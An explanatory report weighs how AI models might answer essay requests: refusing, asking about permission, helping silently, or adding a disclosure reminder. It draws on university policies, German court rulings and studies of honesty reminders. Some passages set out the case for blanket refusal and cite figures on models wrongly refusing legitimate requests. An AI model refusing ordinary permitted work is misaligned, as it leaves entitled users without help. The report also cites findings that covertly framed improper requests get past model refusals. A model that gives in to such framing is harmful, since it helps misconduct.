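# Reminding users to disclose AI assistance instead of refusing or questioning them

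## What is a disclosure reminder, and what would it replace?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write essays, reports and manuscripts on request. Many of the people who ask for them are subject to a disclosure rule, which is a requirement by a school, journal, employer, court or platform that they state their use of AI. The assistant usually has no access to that rule. With a disclosure reminder, the assistant helps in full and adds a short note that the user's course, employer or publisher may require them to say they used AI. The assistant could instead refuse, ask whether the user has permission before helping, or help without mentioning disclosure.

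### One request, four replies

Take a student who types, "Write me a 1,500-word history essay on the causes of the Peasants' Revolt of 1381 for my module."

A refusal might read, "I can't write the whole essay, but I can help you write it. Shall we start with an outline, or with the causes you find most convincing?" For *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), researchers instructed a restricted chatbot to respond this way, politely declining to write complete essays and offering brainstorming, an outline, tips or questions instead.

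With a permission question, the assistant asks, "Does your module allow you to use AI for this essay?" and gives no help until the student answers. With silent help, the student gets the full 1,500-word essay and no mention of disclosure. A disclosure reminder adds one sentence to the same essay: "If you plan to hand this in, check whether your module requires you to say that you used AI."

Silent help is probably the nearest of the four to what models do now. *EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on risky requests from school students and teachers, and graded the replies as refusals, safe alternatives, risky help with a warning, or risky help without one. When the request involved misconduct by a student, the models supplied the risky content 80.3% of the time and flatly refused about 1% of the time. Across all the kinds of risk tested, only 8.6% to 28.9%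 of risky replies carried a warning, depending on the model. The scale treats help with a warning as the second-worst outcome. That makes sense in the test, because the researchers had another model write each request around a hidden bad intent, but an assistant that receives the history request doesn't know what the user intends.

### What the assistant cannot know

A student who writes "for my module" is taking a course but may not plan to submit the text. They may want a specimen answer to revise from, or an essay to critique in a seminar. The same essay could be used for either purpose or submitted as the student's own work. Park and colleagues observe that an essay may be harmless in itself, while a submission-ready essay for a student to copy facilitates misconduct.

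The assistant also can't see which rule applies. Wichita State University gives students three possible rules for an assignment, from no AI to broad use with transparency, and tells them that the instructor's guidance comes first. The University of Delaware's *AI in Education* page lists four policies and leaves the choice to the professor. At Yeshiva University, undergraduates should assume that they cannot use AI in any form unless their professor allows it. Two students in neighbouring classrooms could therefore send the same message under opposite rules. Others may have no AI rule to follow. According to OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, many school districts and universities do not account for generative AI in their honesty policies.

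Even with the module handbook in front of it, an assistant could not tell whether the student had read it.

Some specialized tools avoid part of this problem. PeteChat, a university assistant described in *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026), detects questions that resemble an active assignment. It then withholds the complete solution, gives hints that follow the instructor's method, and shows a banner reminding students of course and university policies. This works only if the tool can recognize current assignments, whereas a general-purpose assistant has only the user's one sentence and perhaps some earlier conversation.

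Asking the student for the missing information settles very little. *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves, and a student can easily type a false "yes". Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message takes almost no effort and nobody can check it, so a person who gains by lying can send the same message as a person telling the truth.

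Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, since a model's way of answering it is in effect a policy for all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 are allowed to use AI for the essay, 200 don't know their module's rule, and 100 know that the module forbids AI and intend to use it anyway. If the assistant asks whether they have permission, 700 truthfully say yes, 100 falsely say yes, and 200 say they don't know. Knowing rule-breakers were 10% of the original group and are 12.5% of the 800 who said yes. Asking lets the assistant identify the 200 students who need information, but it still can't tell the dishonest students from those who have permission.

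In practice, some users who are willing to keep quiet might hesitate to type a lie, and some who know of a ban would admit it, so the question may still deter a few people. But asking doesn't verify anything, and an assistant that refuses whenever users answer candidly teaches them to be less open.

There is some evidence that users already get less help when they are candid than when they leave out awkward details. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) put 1,350 research requests to eight models. The models refused 85% of the improper requests that presented the violation most openly, but only 33% of those that presented it most covertly. When asked directly, they had classed 91% of the covert requests as misconduct, so failure to recognize the problem explains little of the difference.

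### The best case for each reply

The case for refusing rests on the purpose of an essay. The University of Puget Sound's writing guide explains that professors assign essays to make students explore an idea in depth. Yale's Poorvu Center for Teaching and Learning, quoted in NewsNation's *Do’s and don’ts of using AI to help with schoolwork*, tells students that if a chatbot writes for them, they will learn less and do worse in later exams. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, says that handing over intellectual effort can also weaken a student's sense of autonomy and competence. If these warnings are right, a disclosure reminder doesn't solve the problem, because revealing who wrote the essay doesn't give the student the practice they skipped.

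Teachers make the same case. For *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 computer science students and six instructors. Five of the instructors strongly opposed students handing in generated writing, even after editing it. But 11 of the students used language models mainly to generate their written work, and three said they would switch to another model if one refused. The sample is tiny, and people do not always do what they tell an interviewer. Still, a refusal by one assistant protects learning only if the student does not switch to another.

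Refusal also turns away people with legitimate requests. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked models to judge requests, the models labelled about one in four legitimate ones as misconduct, though in practice they refused only 2% of them. Two changes to the models' standing instructions raised refusals of improper requests from 58% to 86% or 87%, while false refusals rose only to 4% or 6%. That is a reasonable tradeoff when a request contains some sign of wrongdoing. The history request contains no such sign, so an assistant with nothing else to go on would have to refuse every student who sends it, including those whose lecturers encourage AI.

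The permission question has two advantages. First, Anthropic argues that if a user gives false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for the result shifts to that user. Second, the question comes before the essay is written, when a student who had not thought about the rules can still change plans. Doing so is harder after reading a note under a finished essay. The drawback is that every student with permission has to explain themselves before getting ordinary help. A student who answers "I don't know" is left worried and without an essay, and the assistant must then use one of the other three replies anyway.

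Helping without comment treats the user as an adult. Students are responsible for keeping their own agreements with the university, the university has its own ways of announcing its rules, and people would soon stop reading a reminder that appeared under every essay. Some people may also object to a software company policing how students deal with their teachers, even mildly. In a March 2026 post about the Model Spec, its published guidance for model behaviour, OpenAI wrote that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality very broadly. That argument concerns obedience, and a one-line note is much less intrusive, but it could raise a similar objection. The drawback of silence is that a student who didn't know there was a rule might face a disciplinary meeting that a one-sentence reminder could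 have prevented.

With a disclosure reminder, that student gets the missing sentence and everyone else gets the essay without delay. The assistant doesn't have to guess correctly, because the student can look up the rule, which the assistant cannot do. But anyone can ignore the reminder, and it can mislead students where the rule bans AI outright. A note such as "remember to cite your use of AI" would suggest to a Yeshiva undergraduate that citing is enough, when the default there is not to use AI at all. Telling the student to check the rule avoids most of this trouble, though a student in a hurry may still conclude that disclosure makes any use of AI acceptable.

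### Inform, prompt, persuade

The same sentence reaches people in quite different positions, and what it would have to do for each of them differs.

A reminder can inform students who do not know that a rule exists, and such students are not rare. San José State University's *I Don't Allow ChatGPT in Assignments*, a page of advice for its teaching staff, warns that punishing a student may not be appropriate if the teacher never made expectations clear. The reminder tells these students only that a rule may exist, so its success depends on whether they look up what the rule says.

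Another student read the syllabus in September, agreed with it, and is finishing the essay at two in the morning in December. The reminder then serves to bring back something the student already knows and accepts, so its timing matters far more than its content. A student who sees the reminder beside the draft may forget it again before uploading the file, perhaps days later and on another website.

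Persuading a student who knows the rule, remembers it, and would rather not comply is much harder. Lin and colleagues interviewed some students who edited generated text partly to avoid a high score from AI detection software. One student combined the output of several models and noted that this also lowered the score slightly. Someone already working around detection learns nothing from a note that a disclosure rule may exist, and the note doesn't make discovery more likely. OpenAI advises educators that detectors are unreliable and that small edits can defeat them. A reminder could persuade this student only by appealing to their conscience or by making them think someone has noticed.

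Confusing these jobs makes it easy to misread the evidence. If an experiment explains the rule to every participant first and then finds that a reminder changes nothing, it provides little evidence about people who have never heard of the rule. If a reminder raises disclosure among first-year students, it may be because it informed them of the rule, and the effect could vanish once they all know it. Any average result also depends on how many people of each kind were in the study.

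### Norms, moralizing and what remains to settle

The written rules rest on shared expectations, which can be called provenance norms, about who or what may produce a piece of work and what its audience must be told about that. Few people mind when a politician uses a speechwriter, but the expectation for a student essay is much stricter, and it isn't always clear what it rules out. *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), a study based on interviews with educators, quotes an account of a writer who composed a text in Chinese, put it through Google Translate and then Grammarly, and gave it to a friend to correct. A language teacher and a chemistry teacher could reasonably disagree about whether the result is the writer's own work, because they may want different things from it.

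The definition covers both what the audience must be told and who may produce the work. A disclosure reminder addresses only the first part, and the case for refusal is based on the second.

Moralizing means telling users what is right when they did not ask, in a way that implies they may do wrong. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains an example in which a student says they have not studied for tomorrow's test and are thinking of ways to cheat. One sample reply is a bare refusal. The other, from a prompt designed to elicit care, sympathizes, explains that cheating undermines the student's personal integrity, recommends treating the episode as a lesson in time management, and links integrity to genuine confidence before offering help with preparing for the test. The student with the history essay has more reason to resent a lecture because, unlike this student, they never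 brought up cheating. A one-sentence reminder is much shorter and milder, but it is also unsolicited, and a sensitive reader could hear an accusation in it.

Whether assistants should adopt the practice depends on three questions. Does a reminder change what people do, and for which of its three purposes? Do users see it as useful information or as moralizing? If they do disclose, does that satisfy the interests behind the norms, or do teachers, employers and readers want something that a statement of AI use cannot provide? The answers may not all favor reminders. For example, a reminder might lead a student to disclose AI use honestly, but the history lecturer would still receive an essay that the student did not write.

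## What do disclosure rules ask for, and how often do people comply?

A user who is reminded to disclose AI assistance will need to find the rule that applies. Depending on where the work is going, the rule may require the exact prompt they typed or only a single tag added on a website, or there may be no written rule.

### University courses

Students at German universities commonly sign a declaration that they wrote a paper independently, and some universities have tied their AI rules to this declaration. Under Universität Koblenz's *Ampelsystem zum Einsatz generativer KI-Systeme* (2026), a traffic-light scheme, the teacher decides for each exam how far students may use generative AI and how they must disclose it in the declaration. The decision depends on the learning goals, the conventions of the subject and the type of exam.

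Guidance for students at Universität Gießen recommends not using language models. Students who use one anyway must say so, for example in a footnote at the end of a paragraph, and must give the software and the prompt. If they used AI for the outline, they must add a note there too. According to the guidance, a student who leaves out these notes and still signs the declaration has attempted fraud. Under this rule, the student with the Peasants' Revolt essay would have to mark the entire text and include the one-line request that produced it.

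Jennifer Garcia Ramos's *Development and introduction of a document disclosing AI-use* describes a mandatory form from an honors chemistry course at Louisiana State University. For every use of AI, students recorded the tool, their purpose, the assignment and the outcome as they saw it. The University of Southampton's *Why and how to construct an AI declaration* sets a much looser rule, that students may use generative AI but should never claim that work it created or partly created is purely their own.

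Whether disclosure protects a student depends on whether they had permission to use AI. In an example from Hochschule Düsseldorf (2026), an examiner expressly allows AI if students label what it produced. A student copies in generated material without a label, the examiner notices contradictions and invented sources, and the student fails for deception. A label would have removed the deception, although the invented sources would still have lowered the grade. Labelling doesn't replace permission at Hochschule Stralsund (2026), where examiners may treat any use of generative AI without prior authorization as attempted deception and give the work a 5.0, the failing grade.

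### The Kassel judgments

On 25 February 2026 the administrative court in Kassel ruled against two students who had sued the University of Kassel in separate cases. The university had failed them and barred them from retaking the exam on the ground that they had seriously deceived their examiners by using AI. According to WNOZ's *Kasseler Gericht bestätigt Prüfungs-Aus wegen KI-Schummelei*, a news agency report based on the court's statement, the judges said they had set generally applicable rules on AI in university exams and on how to prove its use.

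MOPO's *KI bei Hausarbeit verschwiegen* describes one of the cases. A master's student in public management submitted a term paper on administrative law and declared that he had written it independently and without outside help. The marker found breaks in the logic, odd structure, and footnotes to court decisions that did not exist. The student then admitted that he had used an AI tool to check and revise his text and adopted most of its suggestions. He argued that this was like searching the internet or talking to fellow students. The university failed him with a 5.0, refused him a second attempt and removed him from the degree programme.

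The court defined deception as presenting work as independent after using help that the rules do not permit. It counted generative AI as outside help, especially when the AI produces content or revises the substance of a text, but distinguished this from checking spelling and grammar. The exam regulations did not explicitly ban AI, but the court did not think a ban was necessary because the student had declared the work to be his own. It treated the deception as especially serious because of the extent of the AI use.

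The student's comparison is partly fair, since a friend who reads a draft may also suggest a better argument. But he had adopted most of the suggestions he received and signed a statement that he had no help.

In June, the education lawyer Sibylle Schwarz (2026) reported in *KI in Prüfungen* that this judgment had become final. The other case, which concerns a computer science student, was then on appeal at Hesse's higher administrative court, so the general rules may still change. The university failed the students' work and excluded them from resits, and the court upheld those penalties, although taz's *Regeln für Hochschulprüfungen* describes the court as having imposed them.

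Two months earlier, a court in Hamburg had taken a similar view in the case of an eighth-grader. He had received the lowest grade for a reading diary in English class after the teacher noticed that its language was far above his usual level. A class test he had written on the same subject was full of spelling and grammar mistakes. Schwarz quotes the court comparing AI writing help to having a third person produce the work. ChatGPT would have been permitted only if the school had expressly allowed it.

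Both courts therefore treated AI as prohibited when the rules didn't mention it, at least where the AI supplies content. A student who searches the exam regulations for "artificial intelligence" and finds nothing might easily assume it is allowed, which is roughly the mistake the Kassel court punished. A reminder to "check your course's AI policy" would not prevent that mistake, but one that also mentioned the declaration the student will sign might.

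MOPO quotes a spokesman for the German Bar Association who advises students to agree on any AI support beforehand and to disclose it openly. A note under a finished essay comes too late for the student to arrange that agreement. These decisions apply German exam law, and courts in other countries may start from a different default.

### Journals, platforms and employers

Academic publishers mostly allow AI and ask authors to report it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computing research, requires authors to disclose their use of AI tools fully and recommends doing so in the acknowledgments. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reports that existing policies cover AI use beyond language-only edits, but give authors little direction on how much detail to include or how to express responsibility for the result.

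A good disclosure statement can be short, like the one at the end of Fang, Wen and Lee's *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026). In it, they report using Grammarly to check grammar throughout. They occasionally gave ChatGPT their own sentences to make them more fluent, then reviewed and extensively edited the results, and they also used it to format a table. A reader learns which tools they used and why, roughly how much the tools did, and that the researchers checked the output. Much of this is language editing, which many policies would not have required them to report.

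The exemption for language editing resembles the line that the Kassel court drew between correcting grammar and revising substance. It is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a spell-checker, because an author who asks for a clearer version of a paragraph may get back a reordered argument and a new claim along with better grammar. The Kassel student described his own use of AI as checking and revising.

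Publishing platforms tend to ask for less detail. The fan fiction site Archive of Our Own prompts authors to add the tag "Created Using Generative AI", which doesn't specify which tool they used or how much of the story it wrote. The blogging platform Medium limits the distribution of undisclosed AI-generated writing and how much its authors can earn from it. Amazon requires some authors to disclose AI material. Fang and colleagues describe all three platforms, and treat Medium and Archive of Our Own as encouraging disclosure and publishers like ACM and Springer Nature as enforcing it.

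Employees often have less clear rules to follow. According to Fang and colleagues, only a small portion of platforms, publishers and organizations have begun to spell out acceptable uses of AI and standards for disclosing them, and in most cases expectations remain ambiguous. An employee who gets a reminder with a finished report may therefore have no policy to consult and would have to ask a manager. Asking would reveal the AI use, which the employee may want to avoid.

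### How many people disclose

King's Business School in London made students complete a form declaring any use of AI in their coursework. Chahna Gonsalves, who teaches there, studied their compliance, but sources report her main figure differently. QS Insights Magazine, which quotes her, reports that 74% of the students who used AI did not declare it, while a Loughborough University blog gives the figure as 74% of students, without limiting it to those who used AI.

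The difference matters because students who did not use AI had nothing to declare. In the first version, 26% of AI users declared their use. In the second, the share depends on how many students used AI. If half did, and only users declared, then 52% of users declared their use and 48% did not. If 88% of students used AI, 70% of users did not declare it. The magazine's version is more specific, but it requires some way of identifying the users who said nothing, which a declaration form can't provide on its own. In either version, a large share of AI use went unreported even though the question was compulsory. Gonsalves describes the form as an exploratory step from around 2023, when the school did not know how students were using these tools, so later forms may have higher rates of disclosure.

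One course at the University of Cape Town reported a much better result. Every student completed the AI declaration when submitting the assignment, and only a handful seemed dishonest. But the course convenor could count only the declarations that looked wrong, so a student who used AI skilfully and denied it would have been counted as honest. Getting every student to fill in a form is also easier than getting them all to fill it in truthfully. *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* (Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu, 2025) describes two management courses at the London School of Economics that went through two rounds of surveys to make sure all students declared their use.

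Almost every student now has some AI use they might need to disclose. The 88% in the calculation above is the share of students who had used generative AI for assessments, according to the 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. The share using AI in any form rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025. As more students use AI, more will fail to disclose it, even if each student is as honest as before.

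The gap between use and disclosure is similarly wide in published research. In a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, 81% had used AI for some part of their research. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles, of which only 2.5%, or a little over 50, contained a disclosure statement. Most of those statements named the tool and affirmed the authors' responsibility but gave little detail about what the tool had done.

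Dividing one figure by the other gives about 3%, but that is not the compliance rate, because the review counted articles in one field and the survey counted people who had used AI in some capacity, perhaps only once. Some of those people will have used it for language editing that they did not have to report, or for work that never became an article. The true rate could be several times higher and still be poor. To estimate it properly, researchers would have to take articles whose authors had used AI in a way that their journal's rule covered, and count how many of those authors disclosed it.

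### Not knowing

Many people seem not to know that a disclosure rule exists, and many others seem to know of one but not what it covers. taz reports that few German universities have clear rules on language models, although their guidelines are slowly moving from listing prohibitions to helping students use AI well. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which many writers did not know when others expected disclosure, what it should look like or how to do it.

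Schools have done little to fill the gap. In HEPI's *Policy Note 61* (2025), only 36% of students had received support from their institution in developing AI skills. This is an indirect measure, since the question was about skills rather than rules. However, 42% of students thought staff were well equipped to help with AI, up from 18% a year earlier.

Clear rules would help a lot if people failed to disclose AI use mainly because they didn't know the rules. A study from Edinburgh Napier University offers some hope, although it concerns permission to use AI instead of disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* reports that 5.2% of habitual users admitted using generative AI "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was not allowed. If these answers are accurate, most students are willing to follow a rule they know about, at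 least much of the time. But the students were reporting their own misconduct, and people who hide AI use from their teachers may also hide it in a survey.

### Forgetting and misjudging

Even authors who are willing to disclose AI use may not remember what the AI contributed. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people did creative writing and idea-generation tasks alone, with AI help, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, the participants often confused their own sentences and ideas with the AI's, and the mixed condition produced the most errors. Researchers may finish a manuscript months after the first draft, so they are likely to have more trouble remembering than the participants did.

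People can also misjudge their AI use while they still remember it clearly. AI help makes a task feel easier, and users may take that ease as a sign of their own ability. They may also stop thinking of the AI as a contributor. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Writers in their study were less likely to acknowledge an AI's contribution than a human collaborator's. Such a person might read a disclosure rule carefully, agree with it, and honestly conclude that it didn't apply to them.

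The exemptions make this mistake easier. Anyone who remembers the AI as having "tidied up" an essay can count that help as exempt, whatever the AI actually did.

### Fear

Others know they used AI and choose not to disclose it. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) draws on *Secret Use of Large Language Model* (Zhang et al., 2024), which found that people concealed their AI use because of how they expected others to judge them. The type of task also mattered, but people's backgrounds and personality traits made no significant difference. If this holds up, concealment depends more on the situation than on a person's character, and schools and publishers could reduce it by changing how they respond to disclosure.

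A study by Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, presented at the CHI conference in 2025, examined undisclosed AI use from the perspectives of students and teachers. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, students changed the tone and style of generated text to hide its origin before putting it into their assignments. These students had not forgotten about the AI or misjudged its role. Some teachers explained their rules clearly and gave lower marks when they found undisclosed AI text.

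Shame, like fear of punishment, can discourage people from disclosing AI use. Ahmetoglu and colleagues report research on "AI guilt", the discomfort some people feel when they use AI for work that is supposed to take human effort. Students who felt more of it were less willing to report their AI use openly. They were also less willing to use AI for creative tasks, so the students with the strongest scruples may be more likely to hide their AI use even though they use it less.

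The fear of disclosing AI use is often reasonable, since writers who disclose it can lose trust or marks even when the rules allow AI. Where the rules ban AI, disclosing it means admitting to breaking them. According to Loughborough University's blog, disclosure rules are based on the assumption that students expect an honest answer to be judged fairly, and many may not.

Fang and Lee propose studying other factors that they think could affect the decision, but do not test them. These include the chance that readers will recognize AI text unaided, the penalty for concealing it, and how often other people disclose. The last factor suggests a vicious circle. A junior researcher who reads 40 articles in a field where 2.5% carry a disclosure statement can expect to see about one, and could easily conclude that disclosure is unusual and that adding a statement would make their own paper look suspicious.

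### When readers want disclosure and writers do not

Fang and colleagues tested whether readers and writers agree about when disclosure is necessary. In August 2025 they recruited US adults and analysed answers from 727. Each participant read one short scenario about a piece of AI-assisted writing, from the point of view of either its reader or its writer, and answered yes or no when asked whether disclosure was necessary. Every scenario stated that nobody had explicitly forbidden AI.

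The scenarios covered writing meant to let readers evaluate the writer (such as a cover letter), to teach and to entertain. They also varied four facts about how the person had used AI:

- whether the writer could have produced something similar without it;
- how much effort the writer put in;
- whether the writer steered the AI towards a clear goal or let it take the lead;
- whether the writer used the AI's text directly or only as a reference.

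The main result is that writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of thinking disclosure necessary. Odds are the number of people who say yes for each person who says no, so this does not mean that the share of writers saying yes was 79.7% smaller. If 80 of 100 readers said yes, their odds would be 4 to 1. Odds 79.7% lower would be about 0.81 to 1, which means about 45 writers in 100 would say yes. If 50 of 100 readers said yes, the same reduction would give about 17 writers in 100.

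The 79.7% figure also compares readers and writers only when all four facts are at their low setting, because the researchers let the effect of each fact differ between the two groups. In that case, the writer could not have done the work alone, made little effort, let the AI lead, and used its text only as a reference. If the writer steers the AI and the other three facts stay the same, the coefficients imply that writers have only about 5% lower odds than readers.

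The table shows what this would look like if 80% of readers wanted disclosure when the AI took the lead. The 80% figure is invented, and the other three are calculated from it using the study's coefficients.

| | Readers who think disclosure necessary | Writers who think disclosure necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The AI took the lead | 80% | 45% |
| The writer steered the AI | 54% | 53% |

Readers are much more interested in disclosure when the AI took the lead, while writers think it slightly less necessary. The study gives strong evidence that the two groups respond differently. Its evidence that writers become less inclined to disclose is weaker, because their shift is small compared with the published margins of error and could be chance.

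The researchers suggest that writers may credit themselves too much for a good result or no longer notice the AI because so many writing tools include it. Neither explanation fully accounts for the role of steering. Perhaps a person who typed one line and accepted the answer remembers doing almost nothing with AI and so feels there is little to report, while a reader looking at the same facts thinks the AI did nearly all the work.

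Both groups were more likely to want disclosure when the writer had used the AI's text directly or could not have written something similar without it. The amount of effort made no significant difference, and neither did the purpose of the writing. The result for purpose is odd, since AI help would seem to be more of a problem in a cover letter than in a casual blog post.

Participants were answering questions about imaginary cases, and someone who calls disclosure necessary might still leave it out of a real job application. The researchers note that people playing the writer had a reason to answer yes, to appear honest, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one.

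The history essay from the start of this report is close to the kind of case where people disagree most about disclosure. The student types one sentence, the AI takes the lead in the writing, and the student may submit its text directly. A lecturer would have strong reasons to want disclosure, but writers in the student's situation are the least likely to see the need for it.

### Which causes a reminder could address

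A reminder is most likely to work with people who do not know that a disclosure rule may exist, though some who check will find that their regulations, like those in the Kassel case, contain no such rule.

A reminder can also help people who would otherwise forget, particularly if they make a record at the time. An author who notes today that ChatGPT drafted the second section won't have to remember it in six months. Reading the reminder without writing anything down would still leave the author relying on memory.

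People who misjudge their own use need more than a mention of the rule. If the assistant says only "Your publisher may require you to disclose AI use", they still have to decide whether their use counts, which is what they get wrong. The assistant could instead say what it did, for example that it drafted the whole essay, and add that many courses treat this differently from correcting grammar. It knows what it did from the conversation, and doesn't need to know the rule or the user's intentions. Fang and colleagues propose something similar for publishing platforms, with stronger prompts when the AI took the lead and weaker ones when the writer was steering, but they have not tested whether such prompts would work.

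A reminder does very little to reduce fear, because it can't guarantee that a teacher will be fair or that an editor won't think less of the work. For a student who has already broken a ban, it is only a reminder that there is something to confess. Wonkhe (2026) sorts students into those determined to use AI whatever the rules, those who become tempted under pressure, and those who avoid it or limit themselves to uses they can defend. A polite reminder won't sway the determined group. The last group might welcome one, since they care about the limits but could still be wrong about what a particular course allows. Students under pressure are harder to predict, because a deadline can make someone forget a rule or decide to ignore it.

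The King's figure is a reason not to expect too much from reminders. Those students had to complete a form that stated the rule and included a direct question about it, which is a stronger prompt than an optional note from a chatbot, and many still did not declare their AI use. Ignorance of the requirement is unlikely to explain this, unless they skipped the form's wording. The assistant's one advantage over the form is that it can remind students earlier, while they can still email the lecturer or write a different essay.

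## Do reminders from schools and other institutions make people more honest?

Schools, tax offices and employers have long asked people to be honest, and researchers have tested several of their methods. A rule reminder states only the rule, while a sanction reminder also states the punishment for breaking it. With an honesty oath, people promise before a task to be honest, usually by signing or typing something. Most of the studies measure cheating in exams or in games played for money. Some found large improvements, others found none, and in one German exam cheating doubled.

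### Reminders printed on the quiz

The best results for reminders come from a university in eastern China. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with second-year students taking an unsupervised psychology quiz. The researchers randomly handed out quiz booklets containing different reminders, according to EdCentral, a digest of education research. To measure cheating, they included questions that students could not solve honestly, according to the newsletter post *honor codes work*. A student who got one right had presumably looked up or copied the answer.

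| Experiment | Message in the booklet | Students | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 82 | 54.2% |
| First | The honesty policy, without the punishment | 85 | 31.8% |
| First | Two real cases of punished cheats | 93 | 22.6% |
| Second | The consequences of cheating | 128 | 26.6% |
| Second | The consequences, and a note that this was a "trust exam" | 125 | 24.0% |
| Second | The consequences, the trust note and the policy | 129 | 17.1% |
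| Second | The consequences, the trust note and real cases | 128 | 15.6% |

If 100 students took the first quiz with no reminder, about 54 would cheat. If the same students got the policy reminder, about 32 would cheat, which is a drop of 22 percentage points, or about 40% fewer cheaters. Assuming the reminder didn't tempt anyone who would otherwise have been honest, it would change what 22 of the 100 students do. Another 46 would have been honest without it, and the remaining 32 would cheat anyway.

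That estimate is rough because each group had only about 85 students. A standard calculation from the group sizes gives a range of about 8 to 37 points for the true reduction. Even an 8-point reduction would be worthwhile, since the reminder is only a paragraph of text.

The second experiment is harder to interpret because every student got some kind of message. Among students who read only about the consequences, 26.6% cheated. That is far below the 54.2% in the first experiment, but these were different students on a different occasion. Adding the policy to the consequences and the trust note seems to have lowered cheating from 24.0% to 17.1%, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

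Published figures for the unsupervised quizzes differ slightly, but by either account below, cheating fell by about half. OISE (2023), the University of Toronto's education faculty, where one of the researchers works, reports that reminders reduced cheating from 52% to 24%. EdCentral's figures give 27% for the two reminder groups in the first experiment combined, and about 22% for all six groups in both experiments. EdCentral's numbers also contain a small error, since 54.2% is 45 students out of 83, not 82.

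Reminders reduced cheating less in supervised exams. In a companion paper from the same team, 68% of students cheated without a reminder and 55% with one, according to OISE. OISE says the two papers covered more than 1,500 students in total, which leaves over 700 for the supervised exams.

*Effectiveness of Unproctored vs. Teacher-Proctored Exams in Reducing Students' Cheating* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes four further experiments that directly tested whether students cheat more when a teacher is watching. The team randomly gave students a supervised or an unsupervised exam, with or without a reminder. Students cheated less in the unsupervised exams, and reminders reduced cheating further. According to OISE, more than 700 second-year students took part. Its account suggests that trusting students may work better than watching them.

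These experiments used real exams, random assignment and a direct measure of behaviour, a combination most research on cheating lacks. But the same team ran all of them, and the effects are much larger than other researchers have found. Another team should repeat the first experiment at a university where fewer than half the students cheat to begin with.

### Promises in exams

Signing a promise had the opposite effect in a German experiment reported in *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned first-semester business students to lecture halls and seats for two compulsory multiple-choice exams. In some halls, students signed a declaration on the cover sheet that they would not use unauthorized materials or exchange unauthorized help.

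The researchers looked for copying by checking whether neighbours' answers were more similar than those of students who sat further apart. Under ordinary supervision, at least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs in the same row had copied. Signing the declaration doubled cheating compared with the halls where students signed nothing. Close supervision eliminated cheating, with about one supervisor for every eight students instead of one for every 44.

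In every hall, supervisors read out the rules and warned that anyone caught cheating would fail, so even the students who signed nothing had just heard the rule and the punishment. Adding a signature made things worse, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the announcement itself helped. Everyone in a hall also had the same treatment, so something peculiar to one hall could have affected a whole group. This makes the doubling less certain than if the researchers had assigned the declaration student by student.

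An earlier version of the work, *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019), traced the increase to students of below-average ability. That would make sense if the declaration made copying seem more acceptable, since weaker students have the most to gain from it.

In *Do academic honesty statements work?*, Alm, Button and colleagues (2026) also chose at random which students had to read an honesty statement and acknowledge that they would follow it. They used exam scores to measure cheating indirectly, reasoning that students who cheat less should score lower. They found no significant difference between the groups and concluded that such statements are unlikely to be a reliable tool, though they allow that other explanations are possible.

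One of those explanations is that exam scores are not sensitive enough to show the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of students cheat, that cheating adds 5 points to a score out of 100, and that the statement stops half of them. The average score would fall by only 0.75 points. If scores typically vary by about 12 points from one student to another, the researchers would need around 4,000 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting that drop. A statement could work about as well as the reminders in China and still leave average scores almost unchanged.

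*The Effect of An Integrity Statement on Exam Cheating by Accounting Students* (Ariail, Khayati and Hulsey, 2025), the Kennesaw study, used 8,465 records of online accounting exams at an American university between 2021 and 2024. Some exams opened with a statement that cheating could lead to a failing course grade, a formal report or a one-semester suspension. Students had to answer "yes" to confirm that they understood and would not cheat. The study did not assign the statement at random.

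Monitoring software recorded each student through the computer's camera and microphone and gave each exam a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The average score was 27.23 without the statement and 24.99 with it. The researchers call this strong evidence that the statement reduced academic misconduct.

A warning about suspension might make students sit still and face the camera without making them more honest. The monitoring software flags behaviour such as looking away from the screen for a long time, though one high score was caused by a noisy dog, and an instructor then has to decide whether anyone cheated.

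The researchers also don't explain why some exams had the statement and others did not. The gap stayed at about 2 points after they adjusted for differences between instructors, years and types of student. But scores averaged 30.68 in 2021, during the pandemic, and between 24 and 26 in each later year, so circumstances can evidently change this score by more than the statement did. The study is reasonable evidence that students behaved a little differently, but weak evidence that they cheated less.

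### Oaths in games played for money

Games let researchers see exactly who lied. In *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024), 833 people watched a computer draw a number from one to six and then reported it. Anyone who reported a five received €5, and everyone else received nothing. The researchers looked at the 691 people who had not drawn a five and so had a reason to lie.

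At the start of the session, some of these people signed a declaration that they acknowledged the principles of ethical behaviour. Others signed a form saying they would not break the rules, which also warned of exclusion from future experiments. The rest signed nothing. The share who lied was 31.1% after the ethics declaration, 31.3% after the warning and 32.5% without a declaration.

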